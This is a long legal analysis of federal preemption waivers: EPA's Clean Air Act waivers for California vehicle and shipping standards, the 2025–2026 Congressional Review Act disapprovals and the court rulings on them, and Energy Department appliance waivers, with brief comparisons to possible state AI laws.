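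Opponents also argued that California didn't need the limits because they would have no noticeable effect on its climate. Supporters answered that section 209(b) doesn't require California to prove a particular benefit, and that no government can stop climate change alone. The opponents' test is too strict, since hardly any state or country could meet it for any climate rule.

Jackson's reading fits the text and the 1977 changes better, although Johnson was right that the waiver's original justification was local. The same difficulty would arise if Congress copied ground (B) into an AI law. A frontier model poses much the same risks in New York as in Ohio, so a state could rarely show that local conditions made its own rule necessary.

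Both administrators also claimed judicial deference under *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court later overruled in *Loper Bright*. Under *Chevron*, courts might have upheld both readings, one after the other. Now a court would have to choose the better reading itself, and a later administration couldn't simply switch back.

### The 2013 waiver for Advanced Clean Cars

In June 2012, CARB requested a waiver for its first Advanced Clean Cars program, which combined limits on smog, soot and greenhouse gases for the 2015 to 2025 model years. CARB expected the program to cut average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars by about 34 percent between the 2016 and 2025 model years, from 251 to 166 grams per mile. The program also included a zero-emission vehicle mandate, under which battery-electric, fuel-cell and plug-in hybrid cars would make up more than 15 percent of new sales by 2025. EPA published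 its decision to grant the waiver in January 2013, less than seven months after the request.

California had again agreed to accept cars that met the federal greenhouse-gas standards. The dealers' association called this a legal admission that the state didn't need standards of its own. CARB wanted to keep the state standards in case the federal government weakened or ended its program, but the dealers said this was a political need that the statute didn't recognize.

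EPA answered that the dealers were really complaining about how strict California's standards were. Under ground (A), those standards need only be at least as protective as the federal ones, so a state standard that duplicates a federal one can pass. On ground (B), EPA again considered California's program as a whole.

The dealers also argued that the electric-car mandate wouldn't reduce smog. CARB expected refineries to produce less fuel as Californians bought less, but the dealers thought the refineries might sell it elsewhere. EPA said that ground (B) doesn't require each standard to deliver a particular cut in emissions. Like Jackson in 2009, EPA also considered whether California needed the greenhouse-gas limits on their own, in case that was the right test. It accepted the state's evidence on wildfires, heat waves and lost snowpack.

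CARB's worry about the federal program proved justified. By 2018 the Trump administration was proposing to weaken the federal standards and to withdraw the waiver that let California keep stricter ones as a backstop.

### The 2019 withdrawal and the 2022 restoration

In September 2019, EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel-economy standards, jointly issued *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule Part One*. In it, EPA withdrew the waiver for California's greenhouse-gas limits and electric-car mandate but left the state's smog standards in force. The U.S. Department of Transportation said the action would help ensure "one, and only one" set of national standards for fuel economy and greenhouse gases.

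One of EPA's reasons came from the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 rather than from section 209(b). That act preempts state laws related to fuel-economy standards. A gasoline car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so NHTSA treated a limit on the emissions as a limit on fuel use. EPA concluded that it couldn't permit California to enforce a rule that another federal law forbade. When EPA refused the waiver in 2008, it had relied solely on the criteria in section 209(b) and declined to interpret the fuel-economy law.

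EPA's other reason was ground (B). It again judged the greenhouse-gas standards separately and said California hadn't shown a direct connection between emissions from its cars, conditions in the state and the harm its residents would suffer. Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, gives both reasons in its account of the later litigation.

EPA could rely on either reason only if it had the power to withdraw a waiver. Section 209(b) specifies when EPA must grant or refuse a waiver but doesn't mention withdrawal. EPA argued that agencies can generally reconsider their decisions, and that Congress would not have wanted a waiver to continue after the reasons for it had disappeared. It also cited the 1967 Senate report, in which the committee wrote that federal officials had implicit power to withdraw a waiver if they found, after a hearing, that California no longer complied with its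 conditions.

California's supporters could accept that passage and still object to what EPA did in 2019. The committee was discussing a failure by California, whereas EPA had mainly changed its interpretation of the law. Under the statute, "no such waiver shall be granted" if EPA makes one of the three findings, which suggests that EPA should make them when it decides on the request. Congress had also made waivers hard to refuse, and that protection would be much weaker if a new administrator could withdraw a waiver just by reinterpreting the same text.

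By 2019, manufacturers had begun investing to meet the standards the waiver allowed, and twelve more states had adopted the greenhouse-gas limits, the electric-car mandate or both since 2013, according to EPA. California and other states challenged the waiver's withdrawal in the D.C. Circuit, but the court put the case on hold after President Biden took office and never ruled on whether EPA had the power to withdraw it.

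EPA restored the waiver in March 2022. It now said that it could reconsider a waiver only to correct a factual or clerical error, or if the relevant facts had changed so much that the original grant was in doubt, and that neither condition had been met by 2019. EPA also returned to the whole-program reading of ground (B) and found that California needed the disputed standards even when they were judged separately. NHTSA had already repealed its rule on fuel-economy preemption, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that defended the waiver in court.

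This narrow view would rule out a withdrawal like the one in 2019, but another administration can reject it as easily as EPA adopted it. It is also a little hard to reconcile with EPA's decision in 2009 to reverse its refusal, largely because it read the statute differently. EPA could reasonably treat refusals and grants differently, since California can apply again after a refusal, while companies and other states invest in reliance on a grant. But Jackson's concession to carmakers over the 2009 model year shows that companies can also rely on a refusal.

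### The carmakers' agreements with California

In July 2019, two months before the withdrawal, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced an agreement with CARB to cut greenhouse-gas emissions from their new cars nationwide by about 3.7 percent a year through the 2026 model year. The federal standards then in force required faster cuts, but the Trump administration had proposed to freeze those standards after 2020. The companies also agreed not to challenge California's authority to regulate greenhouse gases. Volvo joined later, and the five companies signed binding agreements in 2020.

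Unlike a waiver, the agreements applied in all fifty states and didn't depend on EPA's permission, so EPA couldn't cancel them by withdrawing California's waiver. But they bound only companies that chose to sign, and General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported the federal government in court instead.

In the late summer of 2019, the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into the first four carmakers to sign the deal with California. It wanted to know whether they had agreed among themselves to limit what they sold, which can violate antitrust law. The carmakers had a plausible defense because they had negotiated with a state regulator over its own policy. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. That June, John Elias, a career lawyer in the antitrust division, told a House committee that the division's leaders had ordered the investigation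 the day after President Trump criticized the deal on Twitter. The inquiry may have discouraged other companies from signing.

### Equal sovereignty and *Ohio v. EPA*

Seventeen states led by Ohio sued over the 2022 restoration of the waiver, arguing that federal fuel-economy law preempts California's standards and that Congress may not give California a power it denies to every other state. Fuel companies and trade groups also sued, arguing that section 209(b) doesn't cover standards aimed at climate change.

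In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit did not decide the first two claims because the challengers lacked standing. To have standing, a party must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can probably remedy. Any benefit to the challengers depended on how carmakers would react, as Legal Planet's *California Wins Major Clean Air Act/Climate Change Case in D.C. Circuit* explains. The court thought the challengers hadn't shown that carmakers would build more gasoline cars if it struck down the waiver.

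The court did decide the constitutional claim. The states relied on the principle of equal sovereignty and on *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules. According to the law firm Jones Day's *DC Circuit Court of Appeals Rejects Challenge to California's Limits*, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the states because the Commerce Clause gives Congress full power over interstate commerce.

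EPA and the states supporting it pointed out that the challengers wanted to reduce California's power, not to gain more themselves. The court accepted that states can seek equal treatment by having another state's power reduced, which RTO Insider, an energy news outlet, calls a "leveling down" remedy. But no court had used equal sovereignty to limit Congress's power over commerce.

The states' argument that Congress can't single out one state for a waiver would also threaten California's smog standards, so they gave the Supreme Court a narrower alternative, under which only the waiver at issue would be unconstitutional. In that version, California's smog might justify special treatment, but climate change doesn't because other states face it too. The Court declined to hear their case in December 2024. Congress could avoid this argument in an AI law by letting any state apply for a waiver.

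### *Diamond Alternative Energy* and the remand

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the fuel producers' case, but only on standing. It ruled for them by seven votes to two in *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC, et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al* on June 20, 2025. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the whole point of California's rules was to make people use less gasoline and other liquid fuel. California itself had estimated that the rules would reduce demand for gasoline by more than $1 billion in 2020 and more than $10 billion in 2030.

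California had also changed its position in the lower court. When it asked to join the case, its officials said that without the rules companies would build more gasoline cars. It later argued that demand for electric cars had grown so much that striking down the rules would change nothing. Kavanaugh asked why California and EPA were then still defending them. Five carmakers that joined the case on California's side also predicted that, without the rules, their competitors would sell more gasoline cars.

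EPA and California wanted the fuel producers to provide more evidence, such as sworn statements from carmakers. Kavanaugh replied that injured companies would then depend on other companies being willing to oppose their own regulator in public. That was a real problem in this case, since five carmakers had signed agreements with California. After the ruling, a business indirectly harmed by a state standard can challenge a waiver even if every company that must follow the standard is content with it.

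Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. *Quick Take*, a summary for Harvard's environmental law program (Dewey, 2025), describes Jackson's dissent as sharp. Jackson warned that the case would feed a perception that wealthy interests get relief from the Court more easily than ordinary citizens.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit to decide whether EPA may grant a waiver for climate standards, a question the lower court had avoided in 2024. The waiver's electric-car mandate ended with the 2025 model year, so part of the dispute was already expiring, but the greenhouse-gas limits have no end date. EPA's commitment to the waiver was also in doubt because President Trump had ordered the agency to reconsider its approval of California's standards.

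### The end of the endangerment finding

In December 2009, EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Under section 202(a), this endangerment finding required EPA to set its own greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. In February 2026, EPA rescinded the finding and repealed those standards. It concluded that section 202(a) doesn't authorize it to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change.

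Rescinding the endangerment finding didn't itself withdraw any California waiver, and the waivers had never formally depended on the finding. Jackson granted the first one in June 2009, when EPA had only proposed the finding. EPA wrote then that the two decisions involved different provisions and judgments, a distinction Johnson had also drawn when he refused the waiver in 2008.

The repeal makes ground (A) easier for California, because its greenhouse-gas limits no longer have a federal counterpart that could be stricter. EPA had already said in 2009 that it could make the comparison where it had no standards, and in 2013 it approved the electric-car mandate although no federal mandate existed. The repeal also prevents manufacturers from satisfying California by meeting current federal greenhouse-gas limits. CARB had wanted its own limits as a backstop for this situation.

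Ground (C), which requires California's standards to be consistent with section 202(a), becomes a greater risk for the state. Opponents can now argue that a greenhouse-gas limit is inconsistent with section 202(a) because, according to EPA, that section doesn't cover climate change at all. California can answer that courts have read ground (C) narrowly, to cover only manufacturers' time to prepare and the certification tests, so EPA's retreat from regulating greenhouse gases is no reason to refuse a waiver.

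EPA also maintained that section 209(a) still preempts state greenhouse-gas limits for new cars, even without any federal limits. If so, California still needs a waiver. A state could respond that if this part of the Clean Air Act doesn't cover vehicles' greenhouse gases, it doesn't preempt state rules about them either, and no waiver is necessary. That argument would help every state, because the copying rule applies only to standards that the act preempts.

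## Congress and EPA against California's waivers in 2025 and 2026

EPA took thirteen months, from proposal to final decision, to withdraw part of a California waiver in 2019, and the next administration reversed the withdrawal. In 2025 Congress canceled three waivers within four months under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996, which also restricts EPA from granting similar waivers again. The CRA covers only rules. EPA had consistently said its waivers were orders, but it relabeled them as rules so that Congress could vote on them.

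### How Congress cancels a rule

In September 2026, Beryl Howell, a federal trial judge in Washington, issued a *Memorandum Opinion* in a case about California's waivers. It explains that an agency must send a new rule to both chambers of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. The agency attaches a short report that includes the proposed effective date. Congress then generally has sixty days to act, but long recesses don't count, so the period can last for months.

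The House passes a disapproval resolution by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, unless sixty of the hundred senators vote to end it. The Congressional Review Act (CRA) limits Senate debate on a disapproval resolution to ten hours, so a simple majority can pass it there too. The CRA also bars amendments and lets thirty senators petition to force the resolution out of a committee that has held it for more than twenty days.

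The president can sign or veto the resolution. Presidents have little reason to cancel rules that their own agencies wanted, so the act is mainly a risk to rules that a new president inherits. The time limit usually restricts it to rules from the previous administration's last months.

Once the president signs the resolution, the rule has no further effect, even if it was already in force. The agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form", or issue a new rule that is substantially the same, unless a later law specifically authorizes it. The Senate can pass the resolution with fifty-one votes, but the later law could be filibustered and so would need sixty.

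The CRA doesn't define "substantially the same", and the phrase is especially hard to apply to a waiver, because EPA writes the decision but California writes the standards. If California proposed a slower electric-car mandate, a future EPA might consider the new waiver different enough, but an oil company might disagree. Howell expected long litigation over any California regulation that even slightly resembled one that had lost its waiver.

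### The three resolutions of 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order that called for ending state waivers that limit sales of gasoline cars. On February 14, 2025, EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that he would submit three Biden-era waivers to Congress as rules. Howell noted that Project 2025, a policy guide from the conservative Heritage Foundation, had outlined the tactic in 2023. The guide recommended using the Congressional Review Act against EPA regulations and "other quasi-regulatory actions".

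| Waiver | What California's rules require | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Clean Cars II | Tighter smog limits, and rising sales of zero-emission cars until 2035 | 246–164 | 51–44 |
| Advanced Clean Trucks | Zero-emission models to make up 40 to 75 percent of new truck sales by 2035, depending on the class | 231–191 | 51–45 |
| Omnibus low-NOx rules | Stricter exhaust limits for medium and heavy trucks from the 2024 model year | 225–196 | 49–46 |

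The CRA takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions. A rule is an agency statement with future effect that carries out or prescribes law or policy. An order is the final outcome of any other proceeding, including a decision on a license. The APA counts a "statutory exemption or other form of permission" as a license. The CRA also excludes rules of "particular applicability", such as a rule addressed to one named company or state.

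GAO had applied these definitions to a California waiver in 2023 and concluded that it was an order. On March 6, 2025, it repeated that view in its observations on the three new submissions. It reasoned that EPA had judged one state's program on particular facts and given the state permission to enforce it, with immediate effect. GAO added that even if the waiver were a rule, it would be a rule of particular applicability, which the CRA doesn't cover. GAO had also asked EPA why it was sending Congress the decisions when it had stated in them that the CRA didn't apply, but EPA gave no explanation.

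The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises senators on Senate procedure, heard both sides and agreed with GAO. The House still passed the resolutions on April 30 and May 1. Several senators didn't want to override the parliamentarian, so the majority leader, John Thune, sought to avoid the question. On May 21 he proposed, and the Senate adopted, a general interpretation of its procedures under which a resolution would get the fast procedure if it met all the requirements of section 802 of the CRA, or if GAO had found that the agency's action was a rule.

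GAO had found that the waivers were not rules, so the three resolutions had to qualify under section 802, which mostly sets requirements for form and timing. A resolution must use set words to disapprove a "rule submitted by" an agency, and members must introduce it within the time allowed. A resolution against a waiver that EPA has submitted as a rule can meet these requirements whether or not the waiver is a rule, so in practice EPA's label was enough to start the fast procedure.

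The Senate passed the resolutions on May 22, and Trump signed them on June 12. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's rules, according to *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). States that had copied the rules also lost their authority to enforce them.

### California's case against the resolutions

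California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. The case went to Judge Haywood Gilliam in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The states argue that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and federalism, and that EPA acted unlawfully when it relabeled the waivers and sent them to Congress.

The State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from its later case against EPA, argues that all fifty states, through their senators, accepted a fast procedure for canceling federal rules, but none agreed to let Congress use it against state rules. This version of the federalism argument is hard to reconcile with the history of the Clean Air Act. Congress preempted state emission standards in 1967, and it could repeal section 209(b) and leave California with no waivers. The states therefore have to show that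 the Constitution forbids the way Congress canceled the waivers, even though Congress was entitled to cancel them.

That won't be easy either. A resolution that both chambers pass and the president signs is a law. The CRA describes its fast procedure as part of each chamber's rules, which that chamber can change at any time. In the later case, EPA's lawyers argued that a court can't "look behind the curtain of a coordinate branch" to second-guess how legislators reached a vote.

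Section 805 of the CRA also bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission under this chapter." In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Gilliam, held that passing a disapproval resolution is an action under the CRA. The court refused to consider a claim that the Interior Department had sent Congress a regulation a month after the regulation had taken effect, but considered and rejected the challengers' constitutional claims.

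California can reply that nobody in *Bernhardt* doubted that the regulation was a rule. Sending a rule to Congress late is a smaller defect than sending something the CRA doesn't cover. But this reply helps only if Gilliam thinks he may consider whether the waivers were rules.

Gilliam held a hearing in February 2026. The case was still pending in mid-September, Shepardson reported, fifteen months after the states filed it.

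### Six more waivers

On June 12, 2026, exactly a year after Trump signed the first resolutions, EPA announced that it had sent Congress four more decisions as rules:

- the 2009 waiver for California's first greenhouse-gas limits on cars;
- the 2013 waiver for the first Advanced Clean Cars program;
- the 2022 decision to restore the part of that waiver that EPA had withdrawn in 2019;
- the 2024 authorization for small off-road engines, such as those in lawn mowers and leaf blowers.

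EPA said that earlier administrations had wrongly failed to send these decisions to Congress, which therefore never had the chance to review them. On that view, the CRA's sixty-day period had never begun, and Congress can cancel a waiver however old it is. That view fits poorly with the CRA's wording, which requires an agency to report a rule before it takes effect. The forms that EPA sent to Congress listed the proposed effective date as "N/A".

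When EPA issued each of the four decisions, it stated that the CRA didn't apply because the decision wasn't a rule. EPA explained this most fully in 2009, when it said that it had applied existing criteria to one state's request and had decided only California's rights. Any effect on manufacturers or other states, it said, came from other laws. Two oil industry trade associations that opposed the 2009 waiver relied on EPA's position at the time, but by 2021 one of them was arguing that waivers were major rules.

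EPA now said that the four decisions had "prospective, national effects", partly because other states had adopted California's standards. As the State of California pointed out, that reason can't apply to the small-engine rules, because federal law bars every other state from adopting them. In California, the equipment those rules cover emits more smog-forming pollution than all the passenger cars on the road.

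EPA also used the prospect of further action to try to delay court rulings. The Supreme Court had sent the fuel producers' challenge to the 2022 decision back to the D.C. Circuit. In March 2026 EPA asked that court to keep the case on hold, saying its review of the waiver might make a ruling unnecessary. It gave the Ninth Circuit a similar reason for delay in a case about small engines. If Congress cancels the 2022 decision, the D.C. Circuit may never decide whether EPA can grant waivers for climate standards.

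On July 22, EPA sent Congress two authorizations for rules on ships and harbor craft. The first, from 2023, covers ships at berth and extends older limits to tankers and vehicle carriers. Half of all container ships in California's ports must run on shore power while docked, and each carrier's fleet must cut its emissions by 70 percent, according to The Maritime Executive's *EPA Refers California's Harbor Air Pollution Rules to Congress for Review*. The second authorization, from January 2025, lets California require cleaner engines and exhaust filters on tugboats and other harbor craft. The towing industry says the filters could cause fires. By August 10, members of Congress had introduced thirteen resolutions against the six decisions.

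### Why a waiver is an order

California sued EPA in Washington on June 22, 2026, and three days later asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before final judgment. To get one, California had to show that it would probably win and that, without the injunction, it would suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. It challenged EPA's relabeling of the four waivers and didn't ask the court to restrain Congress. The two oil-industry associations joined the case on EPA's side.

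At the August 19 hearing, the judge worried that agencies could decide "willy-nilly" what was a rule and what was an order, but she also doubted she could hear the case (Guillén 2026, *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump's air waiver rollback*). She ruled for California on September 2.

Howell's first reason for treating a waiver as an order was procedural. Under the APA, rulemaking produces rules and adjudication produces orders. EPA had handled California's requests as adjudications, and no law allowed it to turn the resulting orders into rules years later.

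This is a good argument against relabeling an old decision, but it doesn't rule out issuing new ones as rules. EPA already publishes a notice, takes comments and holds a hearing before it decides on a waiver, much as it would for a rule. It used rulemaking in 2019 to withdraw part of the 2013 waiver. An agency that wanted Congress to review its next waiver might run the proceeding as a rulemaking from the start.

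Howell's other reason would still apply in that case. EPA judges each waiver request on the facts of a single state's program, using criteria set by Congress, and its approval covers only that program. This is much closer to granting a license than to making policy. California added that, in the Clean Air Act, Congress told EPA to "prescribe" federal vehicle standards but only to "waive" preemption for California's, and left waivers off the list of EPA actions that require the act's rulemaking procedures.

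EPA's "rule" label has some support because California's standards bind every manufacturer that sells in the state, often for many years, and a waiver lets other states copy them. Howell answered, using a comparison from the D.C. Circuit in 1999, that an agency's order can affect many companies without becoming a rule, just as a class action can settle the claims of a large group of people without turning the court into a legislature.

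She also noted that only a minority of states had copied California's rules. That point is weaker, because those states and California together account for enough new car sales to influence what manufacturers build. But her argument didn't depend on it, because manufacturers' duties come from California's regulations and the laws of the states that copy them. EPA decides only whether federal law blocks those rules.

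On this reasoning, a federal agency would also be issuing an order if it let New York keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents. The agency would be judging one state's law and permitting that state to enforce it, even though the deadline applied to every large developer.

EPA denied that it had reclassified anything, so it gave no reasons for its new view of waivers and named no statute that authorized the change. An agency that changes its policy has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons, especially if others have relied on the old policy. Howell concluded that California would probably win on these grounds too. EPA could still offer a fuller defense later in the case, but it would have to explain away its own statements in all four decisions.

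### Why the limit on court review didn't end the case

EPA relied mainly on section 805 of the Congressional Review Act (CRA). Its lawyers said that the agency had only sent reports to Congress, and that its view of the waivers was part of those reports. They argued that anyone who sues over the CRA has some theory about how an agency misused it, and that Congress wrote section 805 to keep those theories out of court.

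Howell separated EPA's decision that the waivers were rules from its decision to report them to Congress. She agreed that courts can't review the report or what Congress does with it, both of which the CRA governs. But whether an agency's action is a rule or an order is a question under the APA, and courts routinely decide such questions. On EPA's reading, an agency could call a license or an internal staffing decision a rule, send it to Congress, and prevent any court from checking whether it was one.

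She also pointed out that if EPA hadn't reclassified the waivers, as it maintained, it had told Congress that they were rules while believing that they weren't. She chose to accept what EPA had told Congress and treat the reclassification as real.

Two 2026 decisions support different approaches to statutes that limit judicial review. In *Ardelyx v. Kennedy*, about Medicare payments for kidney dialysis, the D.C. Circuit held that judges may check whether an agency's action is the kind that a limit on review protects. The agency won because its action fit the statute's definition. EPA preferred *Mullin v. Doe*, about the end of temporary protection for people from Syria and Haiti. There, the Supreme Court read a bar on reviewing "any determination" broadly enough to cover the steps that led to the final decision.

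Howell distinguished *Mullin* partly because the immigration law in that case protected any determination "with respect to" a country's status, and section 805 has no such phrase. She also thought judges are well equipped to tell a rule from an order, whereas the immigration decisions depended on conditions in foreign countries.

EPA's best argument on appeal is probably that deciding whether something is a rule is a determination under the CRA, and so beyond judicial review. That is a natural way to describe the decision, because an agency has to apply the CRA's definition of a rule, which is narrower than the APA's, before it knows what to send to Congress. The Supreme Court also observed in *Mullin* that if a final action is beyond review, so are the smaller decisions behind it, which helps EPA if its report was the only final action. But under EPA's reading, courts could not enforce the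 CRA's definition even if an agency and a majority in Congress agreed to ignore it.

California also had to show an injury that the court could remedy. Its most obvious fear was that Congress would cancel the waivers, and Howell accepted that this risk was significant. But a court can't order Congress not to pass a law, so she relied on two other injuries.

One was the loss of a right that the APA gives license holders. Before an agency starts proceedings to revoke a license, it must usually give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it. A state whose waiver is a rule instead of a license has no such right. EPA promised notice and a hearing before withdrawing any waiver, whatever its label, but the judge noted that this wasn't the same as a chance to fix the problem before proceedings began.

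This right could give a state some protection even under a statute like section 209(b), which doesn't mention withdrawal. It would have done little for California in 2019, though, because EPA's main complaint was that the agency itself had misread the law in 2013, and California could not correct that.

The other injury was the cost of planning for the loss of the waivers. California relies on them to meet national air-quality standards. If it misses those standards, EPA can block federal highway money, and replacement regulations take years to prepare. EPA called these costs self-inflicted, but Howell thought the state had no safer choice. She concluded from these costs and the lost procedural rights that California would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction.

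Her jurisdiction was also slightly uncertain because the Clean Air Act sends many challenges to EPA's actions straight to the appeals courts. Both sides told her that this didn't apply because EPA had acted under the CRA, and she agreed. But California had filed backup petitions in the D.C. Circuit and the Ninth Circuit on August 11, in case a higher court decided it had sued in the wrong court.

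### The injunction and the votes that followed

Howell's *Order* (2026) required EPA to restore the four waivers' earlier status as far as it could and correct its public statements. EPA also had to stop giving effect to the relabeling of these waivers and to "other such reclassifications", and to report on its compliance by September 21. The judge wrote that she had no power to direct Congress "to unsee what has already been seen", and California hadn't asked the court to make Congress return the reports.

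California asked for a second injunction on September 9. Two days later, the judge declared that EPA had also acted improperly in sending Congress the two shipping authorizations, and on September 15 the administration appealed her first ruling, Shepardson reported.

House leaders took up the shipping resolutions anyway. The Rules Committee, which sets the terms for House debate, sent both to the floor on September 14 by a vote of 7 to 3, and the House approved those terms the next day by 214 to 211, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026). The House passed both resolutions that week, according to the World Resources Institute's *Statement* (2026). The resolution on ships at berth passed by 216 to 211.

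The Senate voted 51 to 48 on December 2 to take up the at-berth resolution, according to Incumbent's *Motion to Proceed to S.J. Res. 209* (2026). The next day it passed that resolution 51 to 46 and the harbor craft resolution 50 to 39, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules for Ships* (2026). The roll call in Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026) shows that no Democrat voted for the at-berth resolution and that only two Republicans, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and John Curtis of Utah, voted against it. Both resolutions fell well short of the sixty votes that supporters would have needed to end a filibuster.

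The American Waterways Operators, which represents tug and barge companies, welcomed the result as a victory for crew safety. Governor Newsom accused Republicans of using "their final days controlling Congress" to take away states' rights. As of December 7, both resolutions were awaiting Trump's signature, according to gCaptain's *Congress Votes to Roll Back California's Controversial Ship and Harbor Craft Emissions* (2026).

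Representative Vince Fong's (2026) at-berth resolution, *Providing for congressional disapproval under chapter 8 of title 5*, disapproves "the rule submitted by the Environmental Protection Agency". Before the House voted on it, a federal judge had concluded that California's waivers were probably not rules and that EPA shouldn't have submitted the at-berth waiver.

### What Congress can still do

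The injunction binds only EPA. If it survives the appeal, EPA can't turn California's dozens of other waivers into rules by calling them rules. But a ruling against EPA doesn't stop Congress from voting once it has received a report. The Senate still voted to cancel the shipping authorizations twelve weeks after the judge ruled on them. An injunction therefore helps most with waivers that EPA hasn't yet sent to Congress.

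For those waivers, the Senate's 2025 interpretation leaves two ways to start the fast procedure. One is a resolution that meets section 802, which in practice depends on EPA submitting the waiver as a rule. The other is a GAO finding that the waiver is a rule, but GAO has twice concluded that such waivers are not rules. Neither is readily available while the injunction lasts. A Senate majority could still adopt a broader interpretation, as it did in May 2025, and Howell left Congress free to do so.

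The case before Gilliam could settle more because it concerns resolutions that are already law. He may have to decide whether they validly ended the three waivers. Congress can end a waiver by statute, and a court would be reluctant to disregard a statute just because the Senate used the wrong procedure to reach its vote. If the resolutions stand, California can't enforce those standards for now.

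The CRA may prevent EPA from granting similar waivers later. It bars agencies from reissuing a disapproved rule, but the bar covers only a "rule". A future EPA could argue that Congress canceled three particular orders and left the agency free to issue new ones. Opponents would answer that Congress disapproved the waivers as rules, so the bar applies. Howell assumed that it would apply when she assessed the threat to California, but her ruling didn't depend on that assumption. If the bar applies, California would need a new act of Congress before EPA could grant the waivers again. Otherwise, the next sympathetic administration could grant them again, as EPA did in 2022.

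## Energy Department waivers for state appliance standards

Any state can apply for a waiver under the federal law on appliance efficiency, whereas only California can get one under section 209(b). The state has to prove that it needs the waiver. Since Congress tightened the test in 1987, the Energy Department has received two petitions and refused both.

### What a state has to prove

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which also preempts state fuel-economy rules, requires the Energy Department to set minimum efficiency standards for appliances. According to *Appliance & Equipment Efficiency Standards* (Ross 2017), the Department reviews more than 60 products, which together use about 90 percent of the energy in American homes.

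Once a federal standard covers a product, states can't regulate its energy or water use, even if the federal standard limits only energy. The Department can also block state rules by formally finding that a product needs no standard. States can still regulate products outside the federal program, such as computers, and set stricter requirements for appliances they buy themselves. They also have some freedom in their building codes.

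For anything else a state needs a waiver. Under section 6297(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, it must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it needs the regulation to serve "unusual and compelling" energy or water interests, either its own or those of a locality. The statute defines such interests by two conditions:

- they are "substantially different in nature or magnitude" from those in the United States generally;
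- they make the regulation preferable or necessary compared with other ways to save or produce energy or water, including waiting for the market to improve the products.

Even when a state proves all this, the Department must refuse the waiver if opponents prove, also by a preponderance of the evidence, that the regulation would significantly burden the making, distribution, sale or servicing of the product nationwide. In judging the burden, the Department considers manufacturers' costs, the effect on smaller companies, the work of redesigning products and the chance that other states will add their own requirements. It must also refuse if opponents prove that the regulation would probably remove a type of product, or products with particular features, from the state's shops. A 1987 Senate report gave frost-free refrigerators as an example.

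The Department must decide within six months of a state's petition, or within a year if it publishes its reasons for the delay. If it grants the waiver, the state regulation can't apply to anything manufactured within the next three years, or five if companies need the time to retool. A state might therefore wait six years after petitioning. EPA has no deadline for its decisions on California's car standards.

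Unlike section 209(b), the appliance law includes a way to withdraw a waiver. If the Department changes the federal standard, anyone subject to the state regulation can ask it to withdraw the waiver, but they must prove that the change justifies withdrawal. The law provides no other grounds for withdrawal.

The test was easier before 1987, when a state needed only a "significant State or local interest" and a standard that was stricter than the federal one and didn't unduly burden interstate commerce. The Senate report on the new wording said that "achieving the waiver is difficult". The Department of Energy quoted that passage in *Energy Efficiency Program for Consumer Products* (2006) when it refused California's petition.

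### California's petition on clothes washers

In 2002, California's legislature ordered the California Energy Commission to limit the water that home clothes washers use and to ask for a waiver. Washers reportedly used 22 percent of a typical household's water. The commission limited the "water factor", which is the gallons a machine uses per load divided by its tub's capacity in cubic feet. The maximum would be 8.5 from January 2007 and 6.0 from January 2010, so a washer with a five-cubic-foot tub could use 42.5 gallons per load at first and 30 gallons later. The state expected to save as much water each year as the city of San Diego used.

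The Department had set energy standards for home washers in 2001 but decided it had no authority to limit their water use. California was therefore asking to regulate something the federal government had left unregulated.

The petition reached the Department in September 2005. In November the Department told the commission that the petition was incomplete, partly because it didn't say whether any other state agency was considering the same issue. The Department accepted the corrected petition as complete on December 23, 2005. It signed its refusal on December 20, 2006, fifteen months after the petition first arrived but three days less than a year after accepting it.

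The Department of Energy gave three reasons for the refusal and considered each sufficient on its own. The first was timing, because the law requires three years' notice and California's first limit was due to start four days after the refusal appeared in the Federal Register. The Department said it couldn't substitute later dates because California's figures on costs and savings were tied to the original ones.

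The Department's second reason was that California hadn't proved "unusual and compelling" interests, although it had met half of the definition. The state withdrew more than six times as much water as the average state. It expected its population to grow by 36 percent by 2025, against a median of 20 percent for all states. Saving a thousand gallons of water was worth $3.15 there, against $2.88 nationally. The Department agreed that these figures together made the state's water interests substantially different in magnitude. It wasn't persuaded that they were different in nature, because California had described its droughts and overdrawn reservoirs without showing that the rest of the country was better off.

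California failed on the other half, the comparison with alternatives. The Department said that the commission hadn't explained its estimate of how much more an efficient washer would cost. The commission had argued that rebates would cost utilities and consumers more than the limits, and that the savings would stop when the rebates did. But for other alternatives, such as voluntary targets, it had relied on a national study the Department did in 2000, and the Department wanted to know what those programs would cost and save in California.

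The last reason was that the 2010 limit would probably remove top-loading washers from the state's shops. The best top-loader on the market had a water factor of 6.3. Maytag said that traditional top-loaders made up at least 60 percent of California's washer sales.

### The manufacturers' case for a strict test

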